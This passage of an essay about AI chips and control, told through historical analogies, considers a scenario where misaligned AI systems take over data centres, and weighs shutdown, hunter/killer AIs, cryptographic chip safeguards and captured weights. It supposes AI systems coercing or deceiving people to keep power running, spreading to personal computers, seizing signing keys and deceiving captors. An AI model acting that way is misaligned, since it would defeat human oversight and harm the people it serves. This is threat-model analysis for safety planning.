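Restricting chips helps least with harms that need only one good answer from a model. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. The design could spread widely even if the model ran on only one server for a few days.

A hacker could also break into other people's data centres and use their chips, much as the Boers raided British convoys for cartridges. The Boers took the cartridges away with them, but the chips would stay with their owners, who can watch for unusual use of power or computing capacity and shut the hacker out when they notice it. He would therefore have to keep finding new victims.

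### When AI systems control the chips

The situation would be reversed if misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims people did not intend, had taken control of the chips and people were trying to use captured weights against them.

Published research on losing control of AI mostly deals with earlier stages, when people can still shut systems down. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes closest to this situation. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. It could survive locally with only some of them. He proposes cutting the system off from what it needs, which is a kind of ammunition control. But he warns that shutting down computers and networks works only if the authorities can reach the ones the system depends on.

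*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI as fairly simple if it is confined to data centres, but much harder, and perhaps impossible, if it has spread to personal computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that switching off one system may not be enough once other systems and people have acted on its output. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants concluded that they would need to know who was behind the attack, but in their scenario there was still a government to advise.

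The proposal most relevant to captured weights is a "hunter/killer" AI that would search networks for a rogue system and destroy it. Gruetzemacher, who takes the idea from the RAND researcher Vermeer, thinks this AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. It would also need chips. There seems to be little published work on what people could do with captured weights after losing the data centres, so the answers below are based on reasoning rather than research findings.

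AI systems might control the software in data centres while people still worked in the buildings and ran the power stations. The AI systems would then depend on people for electricity, and people could cut it off. They would be much harder to stop if they had robots to do this work, or if they could get enough people to do it through payment, threats or deception.

If the AI systems took over only the data centres of the five largest owners, they would have most of the world's AI computing power. Based on figures for the end of 2025, the rest would amount to more than four million H100s. People could do a great deal with those chips, but most are also in data centres with internet connections, where AI systems might take them over too.

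Neither people nor the AI systems could easily replace TSMC's factories or ASML's machines. If production stopped, both sides would have to manage with the chips they had. If the AI systems kept the factories running, their advantage would grow every month while people's chips gradually failed.

People would still have millions of home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be longer, since developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. People could download such models before a crisis and would not need to capture any.

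Captured weights from a large model would mainly help people who still had proper AI servers, such as universities, armies and small cloud companies. If the grid failed, a diesel generator could run one server. The server's owners would have to keep it offline to protect it from hacking. Scattered servers and home computers might be hard for AI systems to find, just as a rogue AI spread across personal computers would be hard for people to find.

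People might also capture chips. If they had experts to set it up, a rack of 72 GB300s could run about 4,100 tasks at once, and it would keep working long after De la Rey's half a million cartridges would have run out. But they would have to move the heavy rack and find a way to power and cool it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose expiring signatures for chips, but AI systems that obtained the signing keys could disable people's chips. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends hardware that lets autonomous systems operate only with cryptographic authorisation. Both safeguards would protect people only while people held the keys.

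A captured rifle works for whoever holds it, but weights captured from misaligned AI systems would be a copy of the enemy, which might give its captors bad advice or try to contact the other AIs. The captors could retrain it. Researchers once removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200, according to a study that Sastry and colleagues cite. Those researchers could easily check whether the model now answered harmful requests, but captors would find it much harder to tell whether retraining had removed a hidden aim.

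People might learn more by studying the copy than by trusting it. They could test how it responded to threats, offers and false information on an isolated server, to get some idea of how their opponents would behave. Many of these tests would work at a few tokens a second, so a shortage of chips would matter less.

Menelik could buy rifles because European powers were competing with each other. Similarly, people might find a supplier if AI systems had taken over only some countries, or if AI systems were fighting each other. China would be an obvious source if it remained under human control, because it makes its own AI chips.

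If cooperating AI systems held all the chip factories and large data centres, nobody would be left to sell people new chips. People would have to rely on the chips they could capture and on any they had hidden or scattered beforehand. Even Amherst, who came closer than most to controlling a whole supply, did not control the French merchants trading across the Mississippi.
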